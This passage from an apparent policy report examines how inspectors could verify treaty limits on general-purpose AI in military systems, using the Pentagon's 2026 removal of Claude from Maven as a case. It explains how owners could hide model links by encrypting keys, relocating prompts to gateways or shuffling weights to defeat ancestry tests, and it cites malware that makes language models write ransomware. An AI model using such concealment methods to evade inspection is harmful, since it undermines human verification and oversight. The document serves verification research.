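The ban clearly covers later models that DeepSeek itself derives from earlier ones. It is much less clear whether it covers models that others derive, because the act doesn't define "successor" or mention fine-tuning. If an American contractor fine-tuned one of DeepSeek's open-weight models to sort intelligence reports, the contractor could argue that it developed the result, and that the act covers successors only when DeepSeek or High Flyer's group developed them. The government could answer that the product is still mostly DeepSeek's model with slightly altered weights, so using the product means using DeepSeek's model. The government's reading fits the purpose of the ban better, but the text doesn't settle the question. A model distilled from DeepSeek's outputs would be even harder to bring under the ban,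 because it contains none of DeepSeek's weights.

The law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), expects the word "successor" to raise "potentially complex questions" and expects contractors to have to certify compliance. For companies other than DeepSeek and High Flyer's group, the statute only tells the secretary of defense to consider guidance excluding AI that the secretary judges a national security risk, and contractors are bound only if that guidance is issued. The Freshfields note and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* both describe the ban more broadly, as extending to AI from any company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The secretary can also waive the ban for operational military activities or mission-critical functions, so a DeepSeek ancestor on a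 list would not by itself prove a breach.

An origin rule could avoid the main ambiguity by covering every model derived from a general-purpose one, regardless of who derived it, and by stating whether distillation counts as derivation. Contractors would then need a lineage entry from each of their suppliers before they could certify anything, and the Army's summary card would not have provided those entries.

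### False and outdated lists

A bill of materials lists what its author chose to include. The signature shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since, but CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate questions and leaves them out of its minimum elements. CISA suggests that buyers who want to check could use tools that analyse the finished program and flag components missing from the list. Such a tool may well find an undeclared code library or a large file of weights, but identifying the model the weights came from takes other methods.

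Even an accurate list describes only a system's components. Friedman and Leiserson warn that it cannot capture a system's state or behaviour at a particular moment, especially when software agents start up for one task, call outside tools and then disappear. Brown and colleagues add that the list cannot show which model produced a given prediction. If the fusion platform's log contains a summary of a drone sighting, the declaration won't establish whether the declared language model or another one wrote it.

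Lists also go out of date quickly. CISA wants a new one for every version or update, but accepts that this could overwhelm the people who write and read the lists for cloud software, which changes constantly. If a state fields 1,000 AI systems and updates each one monthly, its inspectors will receive 12,000 lists a year, or about 33 a day. A program can compare each list with the previous one and flag a changed lineage line, provided the owner issues a list every time. The fusion platform can change without a release of its own, because the company that runs its language model can replace the model behind the same interface. The platform's list would then be out of date, and its owner might not know.

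## Finding links to general-purpose models

An inspector can test a declaration by following the system's connections. A search of the running fusion platform should find exactly the number of language models its owner declared, which may be zero. The search is a kind of security audit, and an armed force's own engineers could do most of it. They would decide where the system ends, list its connections, search its files and watch its network traffic. Then they would trace the instructions that reach its most sensitive functions back to their source.

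### Where the system ends

The fusion platform's owner could describe the system as the software in one data centre, which would leave out the language models that the platform calls. A safer definition includes anything whose answers the platform uses. It would cover the language models but not a headquarters that only receives the platform's reports.

The boundary of an inspection tends to grow as the inspector follows links between services. If a platform sends foreign-language reports to a translation service, that service may be an old program that only translates, or it may pass the text to a general-purpose model. The platform's own code would look the same either way, so the inspector has to ask what the translation service calls, and what those services call in turn. If every service calls three others, following the calls three steps out from the translation service adds 39 services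 (3 + 9 + 27). A branch ends when the inspector reaches a component that makes no further calls or a company that refuses access. In the second case, the inspector should record the link as unresolved.

### Listing the connections

The owner's firewall is a good place to start. It controls which machines may exchange data, and every destination it permits needs an explanation. But a permitted destination may pass the data on to a model elsewhere.

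Many organisations send all their AI requests through a gateway, a server that passes each request to a model and returns the reply. The platform's code then contains only the gateway's address, and an administrator can change the model in the gateway's settings without changing the platform. Buyers have good reasons to want to switch models easily. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because the leading model changes every month and maybe every week. An inspector would need the gateway's current settings and a record of past changes.

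Plug-ins, which are optional add-ons to a program, can add connections. An analyst might install one to draft messages, giving the platform a language model that its designers never planned for. The inspector therefore has to check the analysts' computers as well as the data centre.

Agent protocols are shared rules that let AI agents find and use the functions of other programs. A widely used one is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024. If the fusion platform offers its ranking function through such a protocol, a general-purpose model elsewhere can request a ranking and act on it, even though the platform never sends a request to any model. The list therefore has to include incoming connections.

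### Searching code and settings

A program that calls a hosted model normally needs the model's network address, a key and a prompt. The key is a secret string that identifies the customer, and the prompt is the written instruction sent with each request. All three are text, so an inspector can search for them in source code, settings files and finished programs.

Security analysts searched for malware this way in 2025. That July, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, a malicious program that sent written requests to an open-weight language model hosted on the website Hugging Face and ran the commands the model returned. In September, researchers at the security company SentinelOne explained how they had looked for similar programs. They searched a large shared collection of files for typical prompt wording and for the recognisable pattern in each provider's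 API keys. OpenAI's keys, for example, contained a fixed string that encodes the company's name.

The key search returned thousands of files, many of them harmless, since developers often leave keys in their programs by mistake. The researchers also found MalTerminal, a program that prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It contained the address of a service that OpenAI retired in November 2023, so somebody probably wrote the program before then.

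Malware that calls a general-purpose model usually has to carry its key and prompts because it runs on strangers' computers, but a military system can keep them elsewhere on its owner's network. The fusion platform could send a report to an internal address called "summarise" while the key, the prompt and the model's name all stay on the gateway. A search of the platform alone would find an ordinary request to an ordinary server, so the inspector has to search the gateway too. An owner who wants to hide the link can also encrypt the key, prompt and model name, or have the program fetch them after it starts.

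The intrusion tool carries its own model, so it needs no API key or outside address. But each of its six menu commands probably has a prompt behind it, and finding those prompts would show that the tool uses a language model.

### Watching the traffic

After checking a system's files for services it could contact, an inspector can record its network traffic during realistic use to see what it actually contacts. Encryption hides the content from an outside inspector, but the destination, time and size of each message usually remain visible. Language models often send their answers in small pieces as they generate them, which produces a recognisable traffic pattern even when the content is encrypted. An owner auditing its own system can also decrypt the messages at the gateway.

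The recording has to include the occasions when the system would call a model, and some of these may be rare. Suppose the platform calls a language model only when two reports contradict each other, which happens at random once every 200 hours on average. An inspector who watches for 40 hours has an 82% chance of seeing no call (e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the inspector would have to watch for about 600 hours, or 25 days without a break. The owner's stored network logs may cover years, but a rival would have to trust that the owner hadn't edited them.

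It is quicker to cut the connections on a test copy of the platform and see what stops working. If the platform's summaries stop, they were coming from outside. If they continue, something inside the boundary is writing them, and the inspector should ask for its weights. The test can miss a rarely used function, so the inspector should also do the file search, which may show which functions to try.

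### Verification zones and quarantine zones

Mittelsteadt offers a five-step method for tracing instructions when the owner won't open the whole system. He focuses on what he calls critical functions, the ones regulators want humans to control, such as the decision to use force.

1. The parties agree which functions are critical and which subsystems carry them out.
2. The owner opens those subsystems to inspection. They become *verification zones*, and the owner keeps secret technology out of them.
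3. Sensitive subsystems become *quarantine zones*, which stay closed. Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI, even if it doesn't.
4. Inspectors find every route by which an instruction can enter a verification zone.
5. If any route starts in a quarantine zone, they assume that AI may control the function. If every instruction comes from a human or from an open subsystem without AI, the function passes.

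In his example of a military drone, the weapon-release subsystem is a verification zone and fuel management is a quarantine zone. The drone can pass without the inspector seeing the fuel software, as long as that software cannot send a release instruction.

The owner can separate zones by not wiring them together. It can also install a checkpoint, a small interface that accepts only authorised instructions from authorised sources and whose code is short enough for an inspector to read. Mittelsteadt also describes a "centaur checkpoint", which might let a navigation AI send a weapon coordinates but not the instruction to fire.

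Under a narrowness limit, which permits some AI, the inspector would assume that every quarantine zone contains a general-purpose model. Suppose the fusion platform's owner and the inspector agree that ranking is the critical function, since it determines what analysts look at first. The owner opens the ranking model and the code around it to the inspector, but closes the drone and satellite feeds, the archive of reports and the part that calls language models.

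The inspector finds that the ranking code uses six facts about each detection: its position, its time, the sensor, the type of vehicle, a priority set by an analyst, and a threat score from 1 to 10. The threat score comes from the archive, which is closed. When asked how the score gets there, the owner explains that a language model reads the reports on each vehicle and rates the danger. The ranking code contains no call to any model, but ranking still fails because a general-purpose model can move a vehicle up the list through this one number.

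The owner could fix this with a checkpoint that discards the threat score and accepts only the other five facts, and an inspector could confirm this by reading its code. But the vehicle type would still come from a closed feed, where either a simple recogniser or a general-purpose model that can interpret pictures might have produced the label. The checkpoint can't show which one did, so the owner would also have to open that part of the feed to inspection.

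Even a completely successful inspection would not show that the platform meets a narrowness limit. The inspector could conclude that no general-purpose model controls the ranking through any route the owner disclosed, but the platform would still call language models from its closed zones. It would satisfy a rule that keeps general-purpose models out of particular functions but break the connection rule.

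The same tools would suit the connection rule better if the inspector examined the data leaving the platform. The owner could keep the inside of the platform closed and route all outgoing data through an open checkpoint, where an inspector could check for requests to outside models. Someone would still have to show that the closed part contains no general-purpose model.

Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide like this, and he expects states to introduce zones gradually as they build new systems. He also leaves the operating system closed because he thinks states are unlikely to open it. That weakens any software checkpoint, since the operating system handles the messages the checkpoint is supposed to filter. A checkpoint on separate hardware would be easier to trust.

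### Links through people

The trace in Mittelsteadt's method can stop at a human who may be passing on what a model wrote. This can happen with the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline in October 2026, staff put satellite and drone data from Maven into Claude and other language models to identify possible targets, and often used the technology to write one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. An officer who orders a strike after reading such a brief would count as a human source, even though the brief may contain a language model's judgement.

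Retired admiral Mark Montgomery said in March that the US military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in its war on Iran, with a human still in the loop (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). That is about one every 86 seconds around the clock. Several people can share the work, but before treating their approval as the origin of the instruction, an inspector would want to know how long each of them spends on a target.

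If an analyst moves text by hand between the fusion platform and a chat window, an inspector will find no trace of it in the platform's code. The file search and traffic recording will also miss it if the chat window is on another network. A US official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal, had no API access. If that is right, people are the only link between the portal and other software. Another official has told staff not to bring in any product that they haven't run through AI at least once.

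Inspectors could look for this kind of link by putting an odd but harmless phrase into a few test reports on the fusion platform and later searching the portal's logs for it. If the phrase appears there, somebody has copied the text across. If it doesn't, the result covers only those reports and that portal. The official who mentioned the missing API also said that a paid Claude account on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official didn't claim to have put military data into it, but an audit of military networks would never find a private account. A ban on automatic links is therefore much easier to verify than a ban on any use of a general-purpose model's output.

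### The order to remove Claude

No treaty has yet tested an audit like this. The closest trial is the Pentagon's attempt in 2026 to remove Anthropic's models from its own systems. That attempt centred on Maven, which is also the nearest real counterpart to the fusion platform. Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner after Google left in 2018, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In early March 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. A source told CBS News that its model Claude was mainly used there to sift through intelligence reports, summarise them and find patterns.

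Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27, President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and a week later the military was still using Anthropic's technology in the war, according to Fortune (2026).

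Claude was deeply embedded in Maven, which used several prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's Claude code, according to two people cited in The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said on CNBC that the company was still using Claude, Quartz reported. In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that even starting to replace Claude in Iran operations would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel told the defence publisher Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be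 using Claude AI LLMs*. An inspector who had visited only the Marines would have learned little about whether the rest of Maven used Claude.

The deadline for removing Anthropic's products moved several times. On March 6, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove them, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had to stop using them on defence work by the same date. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical activities with no viable alternative. On April 2 she signed a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days and no longer called Anthropic an "unacceptable supply chain risk", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*.

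| Order | Applies to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | Pentagon and its contractors | August 27 |
| Davies's memo, March 6 | Pentagon systems and contractors' defence work | September 2 |
| Davies's memo, April 2 | As above | September 29 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's memo, July 9 | The laboratory's contractors | September 1 |

The laboratory set its earlier date to leave time for paperwork. The Air Force as a whole had taken until May 21 to issue its own order, which was less than a page long.

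### What the contractors reported

The research laboratory asked its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems and report back by August 1, using an online form. Breaking Defense pointed out that this was hard because software companies subcontract and partner with one another, so a program's user may not be able to tell that it relies on Claude several suppliers down. The law firm Taft, in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, told contractors to list tools built on Claude as well as Claude itself.

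The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found in July that requests to contractors from offices within the same agency also differed in wording, deadlines and scope. Some prime contractors, who deal with the government directly, wrote their own forms for the companies below them. Some of these forms let the subcontractor either certify that an audit of its own systems and its suppliers had found no Anthropic products, or disclose that it used them and attach a plan to remove them by a fixed date. Mayer Brown warned that a careless or incomplete answer could create real legal risk.

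Those forms come close to a sensible treaty declaration, because they require a company to search for a product before claiming it is absent. But a Pentagon official who adds up the answers will be combining searches of different scope. A contractor that searched only its defence work and one that searched its whole business may both report "none".

### Conflicting accounts of Maven

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". He expected to finish the move by the end of the month. On October 5, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, a department official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The department gave MeriTalk the same statement.

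The BBC had asked because several people familiar with the matter said Claude was still in wide use. They said the department had used it for research, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran as recently as the week before the statement. Multiple sources also said Claude was embedded in Maven. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET and a former defence official, said the time it took showed that such models "are not just plug and play".

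Both accounts could be true. The remaining 10% in September might include everything the BBC's sources had seen late that month. The sources were certain that the department had used Claude in the week before the statement, but the published report doesn't say that this use was through Maven. Palantir might also have moved Maven's main functions to another model while some workflows still called Claude, in which case Michael's statement was too broad. The gateway's logs for September would probably settle the question, but the Pentagon hasn't published them.

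The official position remained unclear. Asked on CNBC on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", according to the blog post *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) on Freedom Bunker. He also ruled out the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow. His answer did not rule out office work or research, whereas the October statement made no exceptions. An inspector given either kind of statement should ask which networks, users and tasks it covers, and how anyone checked it.

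The case suggests that even a determined owner may not know where a general-purpose model is in its own systems. The Pentagon could give orders to its commanders and threaten contractors with legal trouble if they didn't answer, but it still depended on self-reports. Some of the delay had other causes. Commanders were using the tool to fight a war, and Scientific American reported that staff had to remove each integration separately and that any replacement needed security approval before it could be used on a classified system. But if the department had kept a reliable record of its connections to the model, it wouldn't have needed to ask every contractor to search from scratch.

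### How a treaty inspection would differ

The Pentagon was looking for a single named supplier, so its engineers could search for Anthropic's addresses, keys and model names, and its accountants could look for payments. A treaty inspector would have to recognise any general-purpose model, including an open-weight one that the owner had renamed and copied to its own servers without generating an invoice.

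The Pentagon also wanted to find the links, whereas a cheating state would want to hide them. The case is therefore a poor guide to how well a rival's inspectors would do, but a useful guide to how long honest compliance takes. If an owner with full access needed seven months, a treaty that gave states 30 days would put many of them in breach even if they had no intention of cheating.

Supply-chain risk is also a separate question from generality. In September, a federal appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, although a California court had rejected the other in August. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, but the appeals court thought it enough that the company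 had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic has challenged the ruling. By the court's reasoning, a supplier's update channel is a link that matters even when unused, and a treaty inspector should list it too.

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other general-purpose models. Michael said in September that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Under a rule banning connections to general-purpose models, Maven would have failed an inspection in February, when it used Claude, and again in October, after the switch. The Pentagon never had to find out how Maven would work without a general-purpose model. Switching a feature off is quicker than rebuilding it around a new model, but commanders who relied on the summaries would have had to go back to reading the reports.

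## What the hardware rules out

An inspector can miss a communication link, and a system may fail a test of general capability only because the tester asked in the wrong way. For some devices the inspector has a stronger argument, because a computer cannot use a general-purpose model that it can neither run nor contact. If a munition's electronics are too limited to run any such model and cannot receive messages, the inspector can conclude without testing it that the munition lacks general capability.

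### Memory

A model's size depends on how many parameters it has and how much space each one takes:

*S* = *P* × *b* / 8,

where *S* is the size in gigabytes, *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *b* is the number of bits per parameter. Developers usually release models at 16 bits and can then round the weights to fewer bits, which saves memory and costs some accuracy. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at 16 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. The recogniser has 8 GB, so the 4-bit version fits easily.

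Much larger models fit too. In July 2026 PrismML released Bonsai 27B, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Each weight is a plus or minus sign, and every 128 weights share one scaling number, for an average of 1.125 bits per weight. By the formula, its 27.3 billion parameters take about 3.8 GB, against roughly 54 GB at 16 bits. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. According to PrismML's description, reproduced in Interfaze's *Bonsai 27B Gguf*, memory use peaks at 5.2 GB for a text of about 4,000 tokens. The recogniser could hold this model and still have more than 2 GB left for its ordinary work.

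The inspector has to count storage as well as memory. *Large Models for Small Devices* tested 4-bit language models on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer with 8 GB of memory and 128 GB of storage. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 35 GB, so it would fit in storage but not in memory, and the processor would have to read it in pieces for each token. If the storage delivered 0.1 GB a second, each token would take almost six minutes. The device would be too slow for most purposes but would still have the capability.

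### Speed

To produce a token, the processor normally has to read every weight from memory. The speed of the memory therefore sets a ceiling:

*T* ≤ *W* / *R*,

where *T* is tokens per second, *W* is memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second and *R* is the number of gigabytes read for each token. If the recogniser's memory delivers 102 GB/s, a 3.5 GB model can produce at most about 29 tokens a second, or roughly 20 words. In a flight of 20 minutes that comes to 35,000 tokens.

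Some models use only some of their parameters for each token. Unsloth's *LFM2 8B A1B GGUF* describes one with 8.3 billion parameters that uses 1.5 billion at a time. At 4 bits the model occupies about 4.2 GB, but the hardware reads only 0.75 GB per token, which raises the speed ceiling from 25 tokens a second to 136. An inspector who calculated the ceiling from the file size would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

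The ceiling also applies to each answer separately. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) estimates the time for one step as the longer of the time to read the weights and the time to do the arithmetic. A processor that writes several answers at once reads the weights only once per step for all of them. If the recogniser's processor manages 10 trillion operations a second and needs two per parameter for each token, it could write about 24 answers at once before the arithmetic took longer than reading the weights, for a total of about 700 tokens a second.

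A small model can make up for its size by generating several answers and choosing among them. Galanti and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight programs for each task and submit one that passed the tests available to it. On four sets of programming tasks, it matched or beat a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model while using about a quarter of the memory. On one set it scored 62.7%, against 56.6% for the larger model. This works only when the device can recognise a good answer, which is easier for programs than for most things a munition might do.

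A device's speed rules out only the jobs it cannot finish in time, and this is a weak constraint for small models. *BitRL* (2026) ran a one-bit language model on a Raspberry Pi 4 in 682 megabytes, and it responded in under 25 milliseconds, fast enough for 40 control decisions a second.

### How small the memory would have to be

The memory argument works only if a device has too little memory to hold the smallest model with general capability. MMLU and its corrected version, MMLU-Redux, are a rough guide to general capability because they consist of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The last column below rescales the results so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, which is close to the scale used for the breadth ceiling.

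The first row comes from mlx-community's *LFM2.5 350M OptiQ 4bit*, with the size calculated from the formula. The next two come from PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 1.7B gguf*, the fourth from PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai* and the last from Interfaze. "Ternary" means each weight is −1, 0 or +1.

| Model | Size of weights | Score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-350M, 4-bit | about 0.18 GB | 30.3% (MMLU) | 0.07 |
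| Bonsai 1.7B, one-bit | 0.24 GB | 43.2% | 0.24 |
| Bonsai 1.7B, ternary | 0.44 GB | 52.9% | 0.37 |
| Bonsai 8B, one-bit | 1.15 GB | 65.7% | 0.54 |
| Bonsai 27B, one-bit | 3.9 GB | 82.8% | 0.77 |

If a treaty counts a model as competent at 0.5, the recogniser's memory would have to fall from 8 GB to about 1 GB. If the treaty caps the average at 0.1, the memory would have to fall to about 0.2 GB. These are rough readings from one kind of test, and even the smallest model in the table is not narrow. Ollama, a service for running models locally, describes it as general-purpose and lists nine languages, though it advises against using it for programming or tasks that need much knowledge. The 4-bit version solved only 2.5% of a set of school maths problems.

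Most of the scores were reported by the models' makers. *BitMTP* (2026) trained a ternary Bonsai 1.7B further and measured 59.7% on the same kind of school maths, where PrismML had reported 74.2% for its release. The two models were not identical, so the difference doesn't show that PrismML exaggerated. The evidence is better for the largest size. Galanti and colleagues tested a one-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B on programming and found that two to four attempts were enough to match one attempt by the uncompressed model. But heavy compression causes odd failures. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026), one-bit and ternary models copied examples from the prompt word for word into their answers.

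Models this small can also process images. Tether AI Research's *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) is a family of image-and-text models with about 460 million parameters each. At 4 bits per parameter, one would take up 0.23 GB, so a munition whose only input is a camera could in principle carry a model that answers written questions shown to the camera.

A vehicle recogniser needs very little of this space. One with 3 million weights at 8 bits takes 3 MB, and an uncompressed high-definition colour frame takes about 6 MB. A device with 64 MB of memory and storage combined would pass, because it could hold the recogniser and several frames but less than half of the smallest model in the table.

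But a maker has little reason to build it when ready-made modules are available. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin modules, small computers for robots and drones, have between 4 and 64 GB of memory. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M* describes running a language model with 230 million parameters on a Jetson Orin inside a humanoid robot. After a little fine-tuning, the model turned a written command into a sequence of walking and kneeling movements. Even a 4 GB module has room for the first four models in the table, so an inspector who finds one cannot rule out general capability from its memory size alone.

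### Why the bound loosens

Nobody has proved how small a general-purpose model can be. The table shows what developers have already achieved, and a smaller model with the same abilities may exist or may appear next year. The hardware argument rests partly on an observation about the current state of the art, so it is not a proof.

That premise goes out of date quickly. An older comparison in Liquid AI's *Liquid Foundation Models* gives Mixtral, a 47-billion-parameter model from late 2023, a score of 38.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options. In the company's June 2026 comparison, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 37.4%. At 4 bits, Mixtral takes 23.5 GB and Qwen3.5-0.8B takes 0.4 GB. The test conditions may have differed, and newer models may have seen some of the questions in training, so the real gain could be smaller than this 59-fold difference suggests. An inspector who had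 taken Mixtral's score as the mark of a general model in 2024 would have cleared any device with less than 23 GB of memory, including the recogniser.

Better training accounts for part of the change. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao et al., 2026) reports that its model with 950 million parameters scored 15.5 on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, while two larger models, with 1.48 and 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.6 and 0.3. In an independent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B scores 216 on an index of general capability, against 171 for the company's larger LFM2.5-2.6B. Compression has also improved. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5 Q4_0* says that the company's newest 4-bit models keep about 97% of their full-precision scores.

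A stored munition keeps the same memory for years while the models that could fit in it get better, so a clearance based on size can go out of date without anyone touching the device. An inspector should therefore date the clearance and leave a wide margin, though it is hard to say how wide. If the smallest useful models shrank by another factor of 59, the 0.24 GB model in the table would need only 4 MB, about as much as the recogniser itself. That seems unlikely, since 32 million bits would have to hold all of the model's general knowledge, but there is no agreed minimum size for a useful model.

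### Receivers

A device too small to run a general-purpose model can still use one running elsewhere, but only if it has a receiver. In addition to the earlier search for calls in software, the inspector therefore looks for physical means of communication, such as antennas, radio chips, cable sockets and optical sensors. A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the munition would work as well as a radio.

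A remote model can direct a munition over a very slow link. A 50-word order takes about 300 bytes, which a link of 1,000 bits a second delivers in under three seconds. The munition doesn't need to send anything back if the remote model can watch the area through another drone. A faster link can send a model to the munition. At 1 million bits a second, the 0.24 GB model would arrive in 32 minutes, within the flight time of many loitering munitions. A device with enough memory could then run it without further contact.

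Satellite navigation is a harder case, because many munitions need a receiver for it. The original civilian GPS signal carries only 50 bits a second, so sending the same model that way would take more than a year. The inspector would have to confirm that the receiver cannot pick up other signals, which is difficult if software sets its frequencies.

The recogniser passes this half of the test in flight, but its owner could load a general-purpose model into its 8 GB of memory before launch. A device with very little memory would be much safer, since nobody could load such a model onto it without replacing the electronics.

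### Inspecting the chips

Mittelsteadt proposes something close to this argument as an alternative to reading software. Inspectors would open a system, or only the relevant subsystem, and look for AI chips. If they found none and could verify that the subsystem had no contact with AI elsewhere, they would assume that AI does not control it. He expects states to accept this more readily than a software inspection, because an inspector cannot easily see a chip's design secrets with the naked eye.

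Mittelsteadt calls the method blunt and recommends it as a first pass, followed by closer examination where needed. Ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and he warns that they may be enough for small drones. That problem has grown since he wrote in 2021. Liquid AI reports that its 230-million-parameter model produces 42 tokens a second on a Raspberry Pi 5 and 213 on the processor of a Samsung phone. Mittelsteadt argued that large, expensive systems need specialised chips to react in time, and that a system too slow to be a threat may not matter much. That may be true of steering an autonomous vehicle, but a munition could still benefit from a plan it drafted slowly.

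The other difficulty he raises is telling the chips apart. AI chips come in many designs, and inspectors would need agreed features to recognise them by. Some also have other uses. Graphics processors, for example, also draw images and run simulations.

Under a narrowness limit, finding an AI chip inside the recogniser is no evidence of a violation, because the same chip could label vehicles or run a language model. The inspector would learn more from the memory. Lamberth and Scharre list hardware restrictions among the possible ways to verify limits on AI, and memory is easier to quantify than most other features of a computer.

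An inspector could test the memory's capacity by filling it with random numbers and reading them back. Recovering all 8 GB would prove that the device has at least that much memory, but not that it lacks a second memory chip. To rule that out, the inspector has to find every chip on the board and establish its capacity without relying on markings, which the owner could have changed. One way would be to take apart a few randomly chosen munitions, which exposes more of the design than Mittelsteadt had in mind.

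The method does not work for the fusion platform. Its data centre has ample memory for large models, and the platform already calls language models elsewhere. Its owner could move the ranking model to a small computer that would pass the memory test, but that computer would still need a connection to receive detections. Cutting the connection would remove the language models, but the platform would then have no detections to rank.

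## Systems built from a general-purpose model

The computers that run the intrusion tool can hold a model with 7 billion parameters, so the inspector cannot tell from the hardware whether the tool is narrow and has to study the model itself. An honest declaration would name the base model, the fictional Larch-7B, but suppose the cyber unit omits it. The inspector then has to find out whether the tool was built from a general-purpose model and, if so, how much of that model's general ability remains.

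### Comparing weights

Developers start training a new network from random weights. Two networks that start from different random weights end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn from the same data. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights and preserves much of their pattern. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to test statistically whether two models were trained independently.

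The tests use a network's hidden units, which lie between its input and its output. Reordering these units, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. To check whether the tool was built from Larch-7B, the inspector measures how similar the two models' weights are, then measures again after each of 99 random shuffles of Larch-7B's units. If the tool came from Larch-7B, the seventeenth unit of one still resembles the seventeenth unit of the other, so the original order gives the highest similarity. If the models are unrelated, this happens only about once in 100 tests. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the pairs line up in the original order.

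Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share a 7-billion-parameter design, and the tests identified all 69 related pairs. In the faster version of the test, the chance of so close a match between unrelated models was too small for the computer to represent. One of the descendants, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as its ancestor's original training used. The intrusion tool's fine-tuning used 7,500 times fewer tokens than Llemma's additional training. An inspector with a library of 10,000 published models could therefore declare a match only when the chance of one so close between unrelated models was at most one in a billion. That threshold would catch descendants like these and produce a false match in about one of every 100,000 searches of the library.

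The cyber unit could defeat this test by shuffling the tool's internal units after fine-tuning, which leaves its outputs identical. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for that case. It matches the units of the two models twice, using a different set of internal signals each time, and checks whether the two matchings agree, since any shuffle should move both sets of signals together. They have no proof of its exact error rate, but it behaved as a valid test should on the 141 unrelated pairs, and the result was almost zero on every related pair. It still detected the relationship after they replaced any one of a descendant's 32 feed-forward layers with a wider one retrained from scratch. They call an adversary who does this only "somewhat strong", and a state that retrained many layers might do better at evading the test.

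Other researchers reduce each model to a short "fingerprint" and compare those. *AttnDiff* (2026) found that the similarity of weight-based fingerprints fell sharply after aggressive pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller. A fingerprint taken from the model's attention, the mechanism that relates words in a text, kept a similarity of at least 0.9879 out of 1. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that heavy fine-tuning also lowered weight-based similarity for some models, while a fingerprint of the computation stayed close to 1. However, *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a weight-only fingerprint that stayed stable under pruning and fine-tuning, so it is too early to say which kind an inspector should prefer. High similarity between related models is also not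 enough evidence, because the number of false alarms depends on how high the most similar unrelated model scores.

All of these methods need the suspected ancestor model for comparison. If the state trained its own general-purpose model in secret, no library contains it. A match is strong evidence of ancestry, even when the inspector doesn't trust the owner, but the absence of a match rules out only descent from the models in the library.

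### Comparing outputs

An owner that refuses to hand over weights may still let the inspector type prompts. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test ancestry this way. They send the same short random prompts to the suspect, to its possible parents and to comparison models that did not produce it, and they record the next token each model gives. The similarity of two models is

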